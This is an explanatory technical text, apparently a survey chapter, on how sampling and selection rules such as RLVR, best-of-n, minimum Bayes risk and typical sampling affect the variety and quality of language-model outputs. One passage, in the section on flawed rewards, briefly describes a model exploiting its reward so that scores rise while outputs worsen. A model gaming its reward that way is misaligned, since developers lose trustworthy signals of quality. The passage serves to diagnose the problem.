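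Other replies report problems that training made solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. A sizeable share became solvable during training, but these gains were increasingly offset as the model stopped solving other problems. Some of the gains may be due to chance, since a model with a 1 in 500 success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. But updating the model only on groups in which none of eight answers was correct raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

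*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how sharpening itself could let a model solve new problems. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. At 60% per step, a 20-step solution succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, and pass@256 is 0.9%. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 80%, the same solution succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and pass@256 is 95%. By the usual measure, this looks like a new ability, although the model could already perform every step.

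The value of k at which the original model overtakes the trained one also varies widely. In a comparison by Gai and colleagues, the model trained with GRPO was 5.1 points ahead of the original at k = 1,024 and fell behind between 2,048 and 3,072. The model trained with their corrected method was still ahead at 8,192. Few users can draw thousands of answers and check them all, so a loss that appears only at such large k matters mainly for theorem proving and for further rounds of training.

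More recent evidence suggests that the gain in accuracy does not require a loss of variety. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 AIME problems, but inserted its trained counterpart's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The mixture recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 and solved 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Much of the benefit of training evidently came from a small number of token choices, and its other changes narrowed the model without adding much accuracy.

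*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a partial consensus that training mostly sharpens a model on problems it already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. This seems the best reading of the experiments so far. Sharpening also makes pass@k an imperfect measure of variety, because a model that keeps one reliable solution to a problem and loses ten others still has a pass@k of 100% on it. The loss appears only on another problem that needed one of the ten.

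### Typicality bias in human preferences

Essays, jokes and advice have no answer key, so developers usually select them with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these comparisons favour probable text. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this preference, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will learn it.

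*Verbalized Sampling* expresses the idea as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real quality of reply y to prompt x, p is the base model, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. Training on this reward with a KL penalty of weight β gives a distribution proportional to

p(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The first factor is the power distribution that a pure probability reward would give, except that the exponent depends on α. When many replies are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the first. In the paper's example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee always tells the one about the coffee that got mugged.

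To measure α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether log-probability predicted which reply people found more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. A reply's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference between its log-probability and the other reply's went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

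This is good evidence that raters tend to choose more probable replies, but weaker evidence that they are biased toward them, because equally correct replies can differ in clarity and relevance, and a clear reply may be both more probable and more helpful. The researchers also report that base models gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across four other tests, but those pairs were not matched for correctness.

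The size of the effect on training is less certain still, because the experiment measured log-probability per token while the formula uses the total. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which would narrow the outputs severely. If raters respond to the average instead, the exponent for a reply of T tokens is 1 + α/(βT). The hidden preference would then narrow short replies far more than long ones, with an exponent of 1.29 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token answer.

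Best-of-n responds to the bias differently because it uses only the ranking of the replies. If 50 replies are equally good and the reward model has no other noise, any positive α, however small, ranks them by probability. Choosing the best of 50 by reward then means choosing the most probable, and repeated rounds would compound the effect as calculated earlier. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n is essentially equivalent to reinforcement learning on a transformed version of the same reward, so neither method removes a bias already in the ranking.

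Replacing the human raters with a language model may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models that seem to prefer their own writing are favoring text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. In the paper's own experiments, later training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed its preferences as a judge.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a way to recover diversity without further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke, because the most probable list of five contains different jokes. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly. The trained model therefore still has much of its variety, even when ordinary requests no longer bring it out.

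### Fine-tuning toward human variety

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning can also restore variety when the training data come from people. They measured how often two independent model replies to the same prompt match, and divided this by the rate for human replies. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied compared with people.

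One study fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a survey question. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, where 1 matches the variety of human answers. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the human level. Training on small amounts of data sometimes moved a model further from that level. Qwen3.5-2B, which had started closest to it, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

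In a second experiment, they trained the same models on human solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of the programs. The starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too varied and both Gemma models not varied enough. Training moved all four toward 1.

Their theory explains why the direction can differ. It splits the expected gap in matching rates into three parts, which come from random variation between training runs, the squared average error, and whether that error falls on answers people commonly give. Only the third part can be negative, which happens when the model gives common human answers too little probability. For a model refitted exactly to k samples, the average error is zero and the first part equals the variety divided by k, which is the loss calculated earlier.

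They also prove that the gap in matching rates cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model, so a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1. This bound is useful for a survey answer but is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1 nat, as it easily can for a long reply.

These results show that fine-tuning need not narrow a model, but expert iteration still can. Survey answers are a fixed target, so training on more of them brings the model closer to that target. In expert iteration, the target is the set of the previous model's outputs that passed the test. Drawing more samples per round slows the loss of variety, but nothing brings back a solution that has disappeared. Skobelev and colleagues also note that the narrowing caused by preference rewards persists however much preference data a developer collects, because the bias is part of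 what the model learns from the data.

### Likely text and flawed rewards

Training against an imperfect test can also damage a model by reinforcing outputs that the test rates too highly, even if those outputs were improbable. For example, model judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers, so training on those scores usually moves a model away from its most probable output, which is often short or empty. Similarly, a test that checks only the final answer will accept a lucky guess, whether or not the guess was probable.

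Small samples, low temperatures and rank bias cause problems even when the correctness test is perfect. Low temperatures and rank bias favour likely solutions, and so do small samples when the developer counts each distinct solution once, as in the model of Gai and colleagues. Typicality bias is a flaw in the reward that also favours likely text.

A developer can distinguish drift toward likely text from exploitation of the reward by taking pairs of replies that independent judges consider equally good and comparing their odds before and after training. If the more likely reply consistently gains, training is drifting toward likely text. The developer can then draw more samples at temperature 1 and repeat the comparison to see whether sampling caused the drift, since a preference learned from raters would remain. If the reward keeps rising while independent judges find the outputs worse,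 the model is exploiting the reward, and restoring variety to its outputs would not fix that.

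## Choosing the output that agrees with the others: minimum Bayes risk

Most of the selection rules so far score each output by itself, using its probability, a correctness check or a reward model. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection compares the sampled outputs with one another and keeps the one most similar to the rest. It is unlikely to select a rare bad output, even if that output is the mode, because almost nothing else in the sample resembles it.

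The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. Someone who has to choose an output without knowing the ideal answer can treat the model's distribution as a set of guesses about that answer, and choose the output that would lose least on average. Researchers usually replace the loss with a similarity score u(h, y), called the utility, which measures how good output h would be if y were the ideal answer. The rule picks the h with the highest expected utility:

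U(h) = the sum over all texts y of p(y | x) × u(h, y)

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible text, or try every possible h. The sampling version draws n outputs from the model, compares each with all n, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity. The samples serve both as candidates and as substitutes for reference answers.

Suppose a translation model gives the empty output a probability of 0.28 and each of four paraphrases a probability of 0.18. Any two different paraphrases have a similarity of 0.8, every output has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the empty output has a similarity of 0 to the paraphrases. The empty output is the most probable output, but its expected utility is only 0.28. Each paraphrase has an expected utility of 0.18 + 3 × 0.18 × 0.8, or about 0.61.

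The empty output would need far more probability to be chosen. If there are many good translations with an average similarity of s, a bad output that always takes the same form needs more than s/(1 + s) of the probability, which is 44% for s = 0.8. The protection is weaker for open-ended requests, where good replies resemble one another less. If good stories have an average similarity of only 0.1, such an output needs just over 9%.

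In the earlier calculation for translation, an empty output with a probability of one in 7,600 took over within three rounds of choosing the most probable of 50 samples. Under MBR selection, one empty translation among 50 samples scores 0.02 and is not selected, so fine-tuning on the selected outputs should make empty ones rarer.

### The mode and the majority vote as special cases

The similarity measure affects what the rule selects. If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, a text's expected utility is its probability, so the rule picks the mode. Eikema and Aziz point out that this is a very strict standard for translation, where many different answers are acceptable. This measure also can't choose among samples that are all different, because they all tie.

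Majority voting applies exact match to the final answer alone. If 30 of 50 solutions to a problem end in 12 and the other 20 end in 15, each solution ending in 12 matches 30 samples and scores 0.6, while the others score 0.4. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) proves that exact match always selects the most frequent answer. But all 30 solutions ending in 12 tie, so a developer who wants one of them as a training example needs another rule to choose it.

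A reward model can also weight the votes. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each sample's vote by exp(r/β), where r is the sample's reward. As the number of samples n grows, the result approaches MBR selection from the ideal model that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β would produce. Suppose six of ten samples give a wrong answer with a reward of 0.2, and four give the right answer with a reward of 0.8. At β = 0.5, the right answer wins by 19.8 to 9.0. The method reduces to the plain vote when β is very large and to best-of-n by reward when β is very small.

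### From speech recognition to neural translation

MBR selection came to translation from speech recognition. In 2000, Goel and Byrne chose the transcript with the fewest expected word errors instead of the most probable one. In 2004, Kumar and Byrne applied the idea to statistical translation, using sentence-level BLEU as the similarity measure. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) reports that both methods beat choosing the most probable output. For translation, the gain was largest when several near-equivalent translations had high probability, as in the example with four paraphrases.

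Early versions of minimum Bayes risk decoding for neural translation took their candidates from beam search and needed very large beams. Eikema and Aziz argued that beam search fills the candidate list with highly probable translations, which may still be poor and rarely appear in random samples. They instead used 30 ordinary random samples and measured similarity with METEOR. The table shows METEOR scores on their test sets.

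| Direction | One random sample | Beam search | MBR selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 20.5 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| German to English | 26.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| English to Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| Nepali to English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 |

MBR selection was much better than a single random sample, but it beat beam search in only two of the six directions. The paper says MBR selection consistently won for the low-resource languages, which is true of the held-out training data but not of these test sets. The comparison favours MBR selection, because METEOR was used both to select its translations and to score them.

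Later researchers replaced word overlap with neural measures such as BLEURT and COMET. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Freitag and colleagues in which expert raters rated outputs chosen by MBR with such measures significantly better than those from beam search.

### Fine-tuning on MBR translations

Comparing every pair of samples for each new sentence is slow, so Finkelstein and colleagues do it only while building a training set. The fine-tuned model then translates with ordinary beam search.

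Their main student was a 375-million-parameter Transformer that translated English into German. For each source sentence, they drew 256 translations, excluding next tokens with a probability below 0.02. They kept the translation with the highest average BLEURT score against the others and fine-tuned the student on it. They also tried quality estimation (QE), a form of best-of-n in which a separate network scores each translation by comparing it only with the source sentence.

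They ran both methods on 30,426 news sentences with human translations, and on 200,000 English sentences from the web. The student learned either from its own translations or from those of PaLM-2 Bison, a much stronger Google model that they had fine-tuned on the human translations. The table shows scores on COMET20, a version of COMET that they did not use to select translations.

| Source of training translations | News sentences | Web sentences |
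|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Own beam search | 57.1 | not tested |
| Own MBR selection | 58.0 | 59.9 |
| Own QE selection | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| Human translators | 61.0 | none available |
| PaLM-2, QE selection | not tested | 62.3 |
| PaLM-2, MBR selection | not tested | 63.5 |

The beam search row comes close to testing fine-tuning on the most probable outputs. Training on the student's own probable translations lowered its score by 0.7 points, while training on translations that agreed with its other samples raised it by 0.2. The first change is small and the second was not statistically significant, but the gain from MBR selection grew to 2.2 points with more sentences. For German to English, training on beam search outputs left the score at 51.8, while MBR selection raised it to 53.3 and QE selection to 55.1. For English to Japanese, no stage of training on beam search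 outputs beat the untrained student on the development set. A beam of 4 rarely finds the mode, so these results don't show what training on the mode itself would do.

Using a stronger teacher helped much more than using a better rule to select among the student's own outputs, but the selection rule still mattered with the stronger teacher. In one comparison, a student already fine-tuned on human translations scored 61.0. Further fine-tuning on PaLM-2's greedy translations raised its score to 61.6, while fine-tuning on PaLM-2's MBR translations instead raised it to 63.6, slightly above the winning entry in the 2022 translation competition.

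MBR selection beat QE selection when PaLM-2 was the teacher, but did worse than QE selection in every run where the untuned student generated its own training data. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that a weak model's samples are poor substitutes for human references, so agreement with those samples is a weaker sign of quality.

Nine professional translators also marked errors in translations from five of the English-to-German systems. The average error score, where lower is better, was 1.42 for the original student and 1.18 after fine-tuning on human translations. Further training on the student's own QE-selected translations lowered it to 1.10. The translators didn't rate any MBR-trained system, so the evidence for those systems comes only from automatic scores.

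### Preference training and instruction following

Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning output discards the rest of the ranking. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead train on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) to raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. DPO's weight β plays the same role as the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

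They used two versions of BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model with 7.1 billion parameters. For each sentence, they drew between 8 and 32 translations, ranked them by average BLEURT similarity to the others, and paired the best with the middle one and the middle one with the worst. Training on these pairs raised the translation-tuned version's beam search scores on Chinese-to-English news from 60.3 to 63.9 BLEURT and from 77.0 to 78.7 COMET. MBR selection among 32 samples from the original model scored 63.4 and 78.3, so the trained model achieved about the same quality without comparing samples. Training on every pair of neighbours in the ranking worked less well, probably because the two translations in many of those pairs differ little in quality.

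Instruction following needs a broader notion of similarity, since two good replies may share few words. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to grade replies, to score each candidate from 1 to 5, with another candidate as the reference answer. They drew 30 replies at temperature 0.3 from each of five Llama models and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the selected reply to one written by GPT-4, correcting for length.

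| Method | Average change in win rate from greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| MBR selection with Prometheus | +3.6 points |
| Best-of-30 with Prometheus, no reference | +1.7 points |
| MBR selection with BERTScore | +1.5 points |
| MBR selection with ROUGE (word overlap) | +1.3 points |
| Beam search with a beam of 10 | −0.5 points |
| MBR selection with a text-embedding model | −1.4 points |

The first two rows use the same grader, so the comparison suggests it judges better with a reference, even one written by the model under test. ROUGE and BERTScore, which compares texts token by token using a neural network's representations, gave smaller gains. Selecting with the embedding model did worse than greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues suspect the embedding model could not detect fine differences between similar replies, and they found that it tended to select longer ones.

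They then ran repeated rounds of DPO on pairs chosen by MBR selection. With greedy decoding, Llama-2-13b's win rate rose by 7.1 points over the fine-tuned model it started from, a much larger gain than from best-of-n pairs chosen with the same grader. The DPO-trained models with greedy decoding generally matched the models they started from with MBR selection.

This self-training uses no human answers, but the grader still brings in outside judgement. So does BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings. Word overlap is the better test of what agreement alone can add, and its gain here was about a third as large.

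*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) applies the same training method to a task with more structured outputs, in which Llama-3.3-70B marks the errors in a translation. The paper samples 256 sets of markings from the model for each translation and compares how much they overlap. It then uses DPO to train the model on the resulting preferences, so that the model can use greedy decoding afterwards.

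### How fast the choice improves with more samples

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a limit on how much the sampling version can lose. They imagine a distribution of human answers and define regret as the expected utility of the best possible output under that distribution, minus that of the output the rule selected. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

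3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W

The first term falls as one over the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The second falls faster but depends on d, the number of dimensions the similarity measure uses to represent a text. W is the Wasserstein distance between the human and model distributions. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where two texts are further apart if replacing one with the other could change utility scores more.

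The proof assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that d is at least 4, and that the same random samples serve as candidates and references. It also assumes the utility is an inner product of two vectors, one for each text. One form of BERTScore satisfies this, but COMET and MetricX do not. BLEURT, which Finkelstein and colleagues used, does not either, because it encodes the two texts together rather than as separate vectors.

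The bound is too loose to guide the choice of n. Regret cannot exceed 1, but with 256 samples, 768 dimensions and δ = 0.05, the bound's second term alone is about 10. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the bound to be tight.

They also conclude that MBR selection tends to approach its best choice faster than a rule that looks for the most probable text. This conclusion compares upper limits on the two methods' errors, which need not reflect the actual errors. For the same d and δ, the MBR limit is smaller only above about 138,000 samples, even with unlimited training data. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect MBR to have an advantage at 30 or 256 samples, though the experiments do.

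The last term, 2W, does not shrink with n. If seven out of ten samples contain the same mistranslation, drawing more samples only makes the wrong choice more certain. One response is to pool samples from several models, so that an error made by only one of them gets less support, though this can't help with a mistake they all share. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, pooled models whose weights differ in ways that the training data leave uncertain. They found better outputs and fewer hallucinations, with larger gains when the models' predictions were more diverse.

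### Cost

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Choosing among 256 translations of a sentence takes about 65,000 comparisons, each of which runs a neural network. Finkelstein and colleagues needed 7.65 minutes per source sentence on one specialised chip, or about 25,500 chip-hours for the 200,000 web sentences. QE selection, which scores each translation once, took 4.2 seconds per sentence on an older chip.

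Fine-tuning requires this computation only once, and smaller samples may be enough. Wu and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 20 candidates for Llama-2-70b, and Yang and colleagues got their best training results with 8 or 16 for some ways of choosing pairs. Thirty-two candidates need only 1/64 as many comparisons as 256. Pooling samples from several models increases the number again. With four models and 20 samples from each, comparing every sample with the whole pool takes 6,400 comparisons, while comparing each sample only with those from the same model takes 1,600.

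### Overfitting to the similarity measure

A neural similarity measure makes errors, and selection favours the outputs it overrates. Finkelstein and colleagues found clear signs of this when they applied MBR selection, with BLEURT as the similarity measure, to a student they had already trained on MBR outputs. The student scored 58.0 on COMET20 with beam search but only 55.2 with MBR selection, below the original model's 57.8. QE selection from the same student scored 60.0, so the student could still produce better translations, but MBR selection no longer chose them.

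A second round of MBR fine-tuning would train the student on these selected outputs, which are worse by COMET20 than what it already produces. The drop was smaller for a student trained on outputs from PaLM-2, from 63.6 with beam search to 62.3 with MBR selection.

Yang and colleagues found the same problem within a single round when β was too small. The table shows results for the translation-tuned BLOOMZ on Chinese-to-English news after training on BLEURT rankings.

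| Penalty weight β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |

A developer who looked only at BLEURT would choose β = 0.3, although the other two scores are well below their starting values at that point. Yang and colleagues noticed repetitive outputs at small β. MBR selection can therefore also lead to degenerate text, though for a different reason than selection by probability, when the similarity measure penalizes repetition too little.

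Testing with a different measure catches much of this, but the two measures can share errors. Finkelstein and colleagues note that BLEURT and COMET20 were trained on the same human ratings, so they also report results on a measure from another family. On that measure, MBR selection improved the original model much less than QE selection did.

### Bland compromises

Agreement is a poor guide when good outputs fall into distinct groups. Suppose half of a model's replies belong to one group and half to another, with a similarity of 0.9 within a group and 0.2 across groups. Each reply scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.55. A rare compromise with a similarity of 0.6 to both groups scores 0.6 and is chosen, even if no reader would prefer it. A reply from one of the groups scores higher only if that group makes up more than 57% of the samples.

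*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example from customer service. The prompt asks for either a list of steps to fix a router or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR selection with BLEURT picked a reply that gave a few steps and then suggested a line for an email.

To measure how much replies of one kind affect the choice among replies of another, the researchers built 3,000 sets of replies. Each set mixed several kinds of dialogue act, emotion or format, with 25 replies of each kind. They then checked whether the reply selected from the full set was also the one the rule would have picked from its own kind alone. The two matched in only 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT, so replies of other kinds often change the choice. The test does not measure how often the rule selects a compromise between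 kinds, because the researchers had the model write every reply to fit one kind.

They tested three remedies. A cut-off treats any similarity below a threshold as zero. Clustering sorts the replies into groups and applies MBR selection within the largest. The third method multiplies each similarity by a measure of how alike the two replies are in structure. In the two-group example, clustering removes the compromise unless it lands in the largest group. The cut-off needs careful tuning. A threshold of 0.7 eliminates the compromise, but one of 0.5 favors it, because the group members' scores fall to 0.45 while the compromise's score stays at 0.6.

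All three methods made it more likely that the chosen output was the best in its own group, and the two that used a trained model of structure helped much more than the cut-off. The results on ordinary requests were less clear. For these, the researchers drew 30 replies per prompt from OLMo 2 13B, used BERTScore as the base measure and had Prometheus judge the selected replies against those of other models.

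| Test | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, later turn | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The gain of 13.7 points is the largest, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so it amounts to 11 more wins. It also came from the method that had helped least in the controlled test and that slightly lowered the other two scores. Eikema and colleagues checked whether gains were larger on prompts with more varied replies and found no clear trend. Only clustering improved all three scores, though by small amounts.

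### Variants from 2026

In some tasks, the best compromise between the samples is a good answer that none of them gives. Suppose three replies to a question list the correct answers A and B, B and C, and A and C. Each reply differs from the other two by two items, so its average distance from all three, itself included, is 1.33. The list A, B and C differs from each reply by one item, so its average distance is 1. Tomov and colleagues construct such answers by including every item that appears in at least half of the samples. This takes one pass through the samples instead of comparing every pair, and they report better results than beam search across question answering, summarisation and translation.

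One method for translation represents each text as a vector and averages the vectors. The average is not a text, so a developer would have to find words that match it before fine-tuning. The expected loss of the best choice may still be useful for building a training set, because a high value means that the samples disagree and that even this choice is doubtful.

Some similarity measures depend on the order of comparison. BLEU, for example, can give one score to text A with B as the reference and another to B with A as the reference. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) use both directions and add adjustable weights for each direction, for the candidates and for the references. In translation tests with 256 samples, the best weights depended mostly on the similarity measure and less on the language pair. They graded the outputs with the same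 measure they had used for selection, so some of the improvement may be overfitting.

### Variety after repeated rounds

Published results on MBR fine-tuning measure quality, and nobody appears to have measured how much variety a model keeps after several rounds. When Finkelstein and colleagues ran a second round with QE selection on the same source sentences, the COMET20 score fell from 59.6 to 58.1, close to the starting model's 57.8. They did not report a second round with MBR selection or count how many different translations the student could still produce.

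The loss could be fast. Suppose 60% of a model's good replies use one approach and 40% use another, and that replies are equally similar within each group and less similar across groups. MBR selection then picks a reply from whichever group is larger in the sample. With 50 samples and ties split evenly, it picks the first approach about 92% of the time. A model that reproduced the selected replies exactly would use that approach for about 92% of replies after one round and almost all of them after two. Keeping every correct reply would leave the shares at 60% and 40%.

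Structure-conditional selection would not prevent this. Clustering keeps only the largest group, so it replaces a bland compromise with the majority's approach. Fine-tuning on the best reply from each group, in proportion to the group's size, would preserve the balance between approaches and still discard isolated bad outputs. But it would narrow the wording within each group, because MBR selection favours the most central reply.

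## Sampling text of ordinary information content: typical sampling

Minimum Bayes risk selection compares finished outputs and discards those that few others resemble. Locally typical sampling works while the model is still writing. At each position, it favours tokens whose predictability is close to average. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues proposed it in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) to avoid both the dull repetition of highly probable text and the nonsense that follows very improbable tokens.

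Typical sampling applies the earlier argument, that natural text carries neither too much nor too little information, to each word. In human text from three tasks, the difference between each token's surprisal and the entropy at that position clustered around zero. The clustering supports the idea, but the fact that it centres on zero adds little evidence, because a model's own random samples also have an average difference of zero at every position.

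### How the rule chooses tokens

At each position, the method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and measures how far each token's surprisal is from that entropy. It keeps tokens in order of distance, closest first, until their total probability reaches a threshold τ. It then rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 1 and draws a token.

For example, let one token have a probability of 0.4 and sixty others a probability of 0.01 each. The entropy is

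0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 4.61 = 3.13 nats

The most likely token has a surprisal of 0.92 nats, which is 2.21 below the entropy. Each of the other tokens has a surprisal of 4.61, which is 1.48 above the entropy. At τ = 0.5, typical sampling therefore keeps fifty of the rare tokens and drops the most likely token. Top-p (nucleus) sampling at the same threshold keeps the most likely token and ten others. After the kept probabilities are rescaled, the most likely token has a probability of 0.8.

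(The paper also writes the rule as minimising the sum of the kept tokens' distances. Taken literally, that would select the same number of tokens as top-p here, since the distances of those eleven add up to 17 nats and those of the fifty rare tokens to 74. The sorting procedure is the one the paper describes for practical use.)

The threshold τ limits how probable a dropped token can be. The rule can drop a token only if the other tokens have a total probability of at least τ, so a dropped token has a probability of at most 1 − τ. At τ = 0.95, the rule cannot drop any token with a probability above 5%, and it keeps all 61 tokens in the example.

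Typical sampling also keeps the most likely token when that token's probability is very high. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.56 nats. The most likely token's surprisal differs from the entropy by 0.45 nats, and each of the others' by 4.05 nats, so typical sampling at τ = 0.5 keeps only the most likely token, as top-p does.

### Human ratings and repetition

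Meister, Pimentel and colleagues tested typical sampling on stories from fine-tuned GPT-2 models of two sizes and news summaries from a fine-tuned BART. Five people rated each of 200 texts per method from 1 to 5, judging stories on fluency, coherence and interest, and summaries on fluency and relevance. The repetition score measures how often a token repeats one from shortly before it.

| Method | Stories, GPT-2 Medium | Stories, GPT-2 Large | Repetition in stories | Summaries |
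|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 4.12 | 4.39 | 0.28 | 4.31 |
| Ordinary sampling | 4.13 | 4.36 | 0.26 | 4.29 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 4.36 | 0.35 | 4.31 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.36 | 0.30 | 4.26 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 4.38 | 0.30 | 4.27 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.37 | 0.31 | 4.32 |
| Beam of 5 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 4.35 |

(The paper's main table attributes the first column of ratings to GPT-2 Large, but its detailed breakdown assigns them to GPT-2 Medium.)

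The methods' ratings barely differ. The standard error is about 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries, and the score for human stories differs by 0.27 between the two columns, far more than the methods differ within either. Typical sampling produced less repetition than top-k, but not less than top-p at 0.95. Its clearer advantage was that repetition stayed near the human level over most values of τ, whereas many settings of top-k and top-p produced too much repetition.

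At τ = 0.95, typical sampling also behaved almost exactly like top-p at 0.95, with nearly the same perplexity and word variety. For stories, the more distinctive setting, τ = 0.2, scored lower on MAUVE, which measures how closely a whole collection of generated texts resembles human writing (0.78, compared with 0.96 at τ = 0.95). Ratings of single texts do not capture this difference, but it matters when building a training set, because the model learns from the whole collection.

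### Later comparisons

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, found that typical sampling scored slightly below top-p on MAUVE for all four sizes of GPT-2. To test whether each method could escape a loop, they took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies, repeated the last three tokens of each five more times, and had the model continue. With GPT-2 XL, the loop continued in 37% of completions under typical sampling and 27% under top-p. It continued in 12% under their own rule, which removes a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the entropy at that position.

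Typical sampling can preserve a loop because predictable text has low entropy. Suppose the repeating token has a probability of 0.96 and forty others share the rest equally. The entropy is then 0.32 nats, and the repeating token's information content, 0.04 nats, is the closest to it. At τ = 0.92, the setting used for GPT-2 Large, typical sampling keeps only that token, so it can't leave the loop while the probabilities stay the same. Ordinary sampling would leave it about once in 25 tokens.

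Typical sampling did poorly with an untuned model on tasks with a right answer. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 decoding methods on Llama-2-7B, using the best settings for each dataset. Typical sampling was among the three worst methods on 7 of 11 datasets with right answers. In German-to-English translation, it scored 20.0 BLEU, against 22.7 for top-p and 28.8 for greedy decoding. On open-ended text, it was competitive with top-p.

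The choice of sampling rule mattered much less for the chat version of the same model, which solved 24.1% of GSM8K problems with typical sampling and 24.3% with top-p. Chat tuning had lowered the average next-token entropy on those problems from 1.05 to 0.27, so there were few plausible tokens for any sampling rule to include or exclude.

Min-p sampling is a newer alternative that keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.2, the cutoff in the 61-token example is 0.08, so min-p keeps only the most probable token, which typical sampling drops at τ = 0.5. Ahmed and Singh compared the two methods using ChatGPT-5 as the judge, and typical sampling at τ = 0.95 won 43% of the comparisons on stories and 49% on summaries. On GSM8K, typical sampling scored 74.4% and min-p scored 75.6%.

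These differences do not show that min-p is clearly better. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that the original human evaluation of min-p had omitted a third of the collected scores, all for ordinary sampling. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) cites an evaluation in which top-k, top-p and min-p scored within a point of one another on GSM8K at temperature 1.

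### Typical tokens and typical texts

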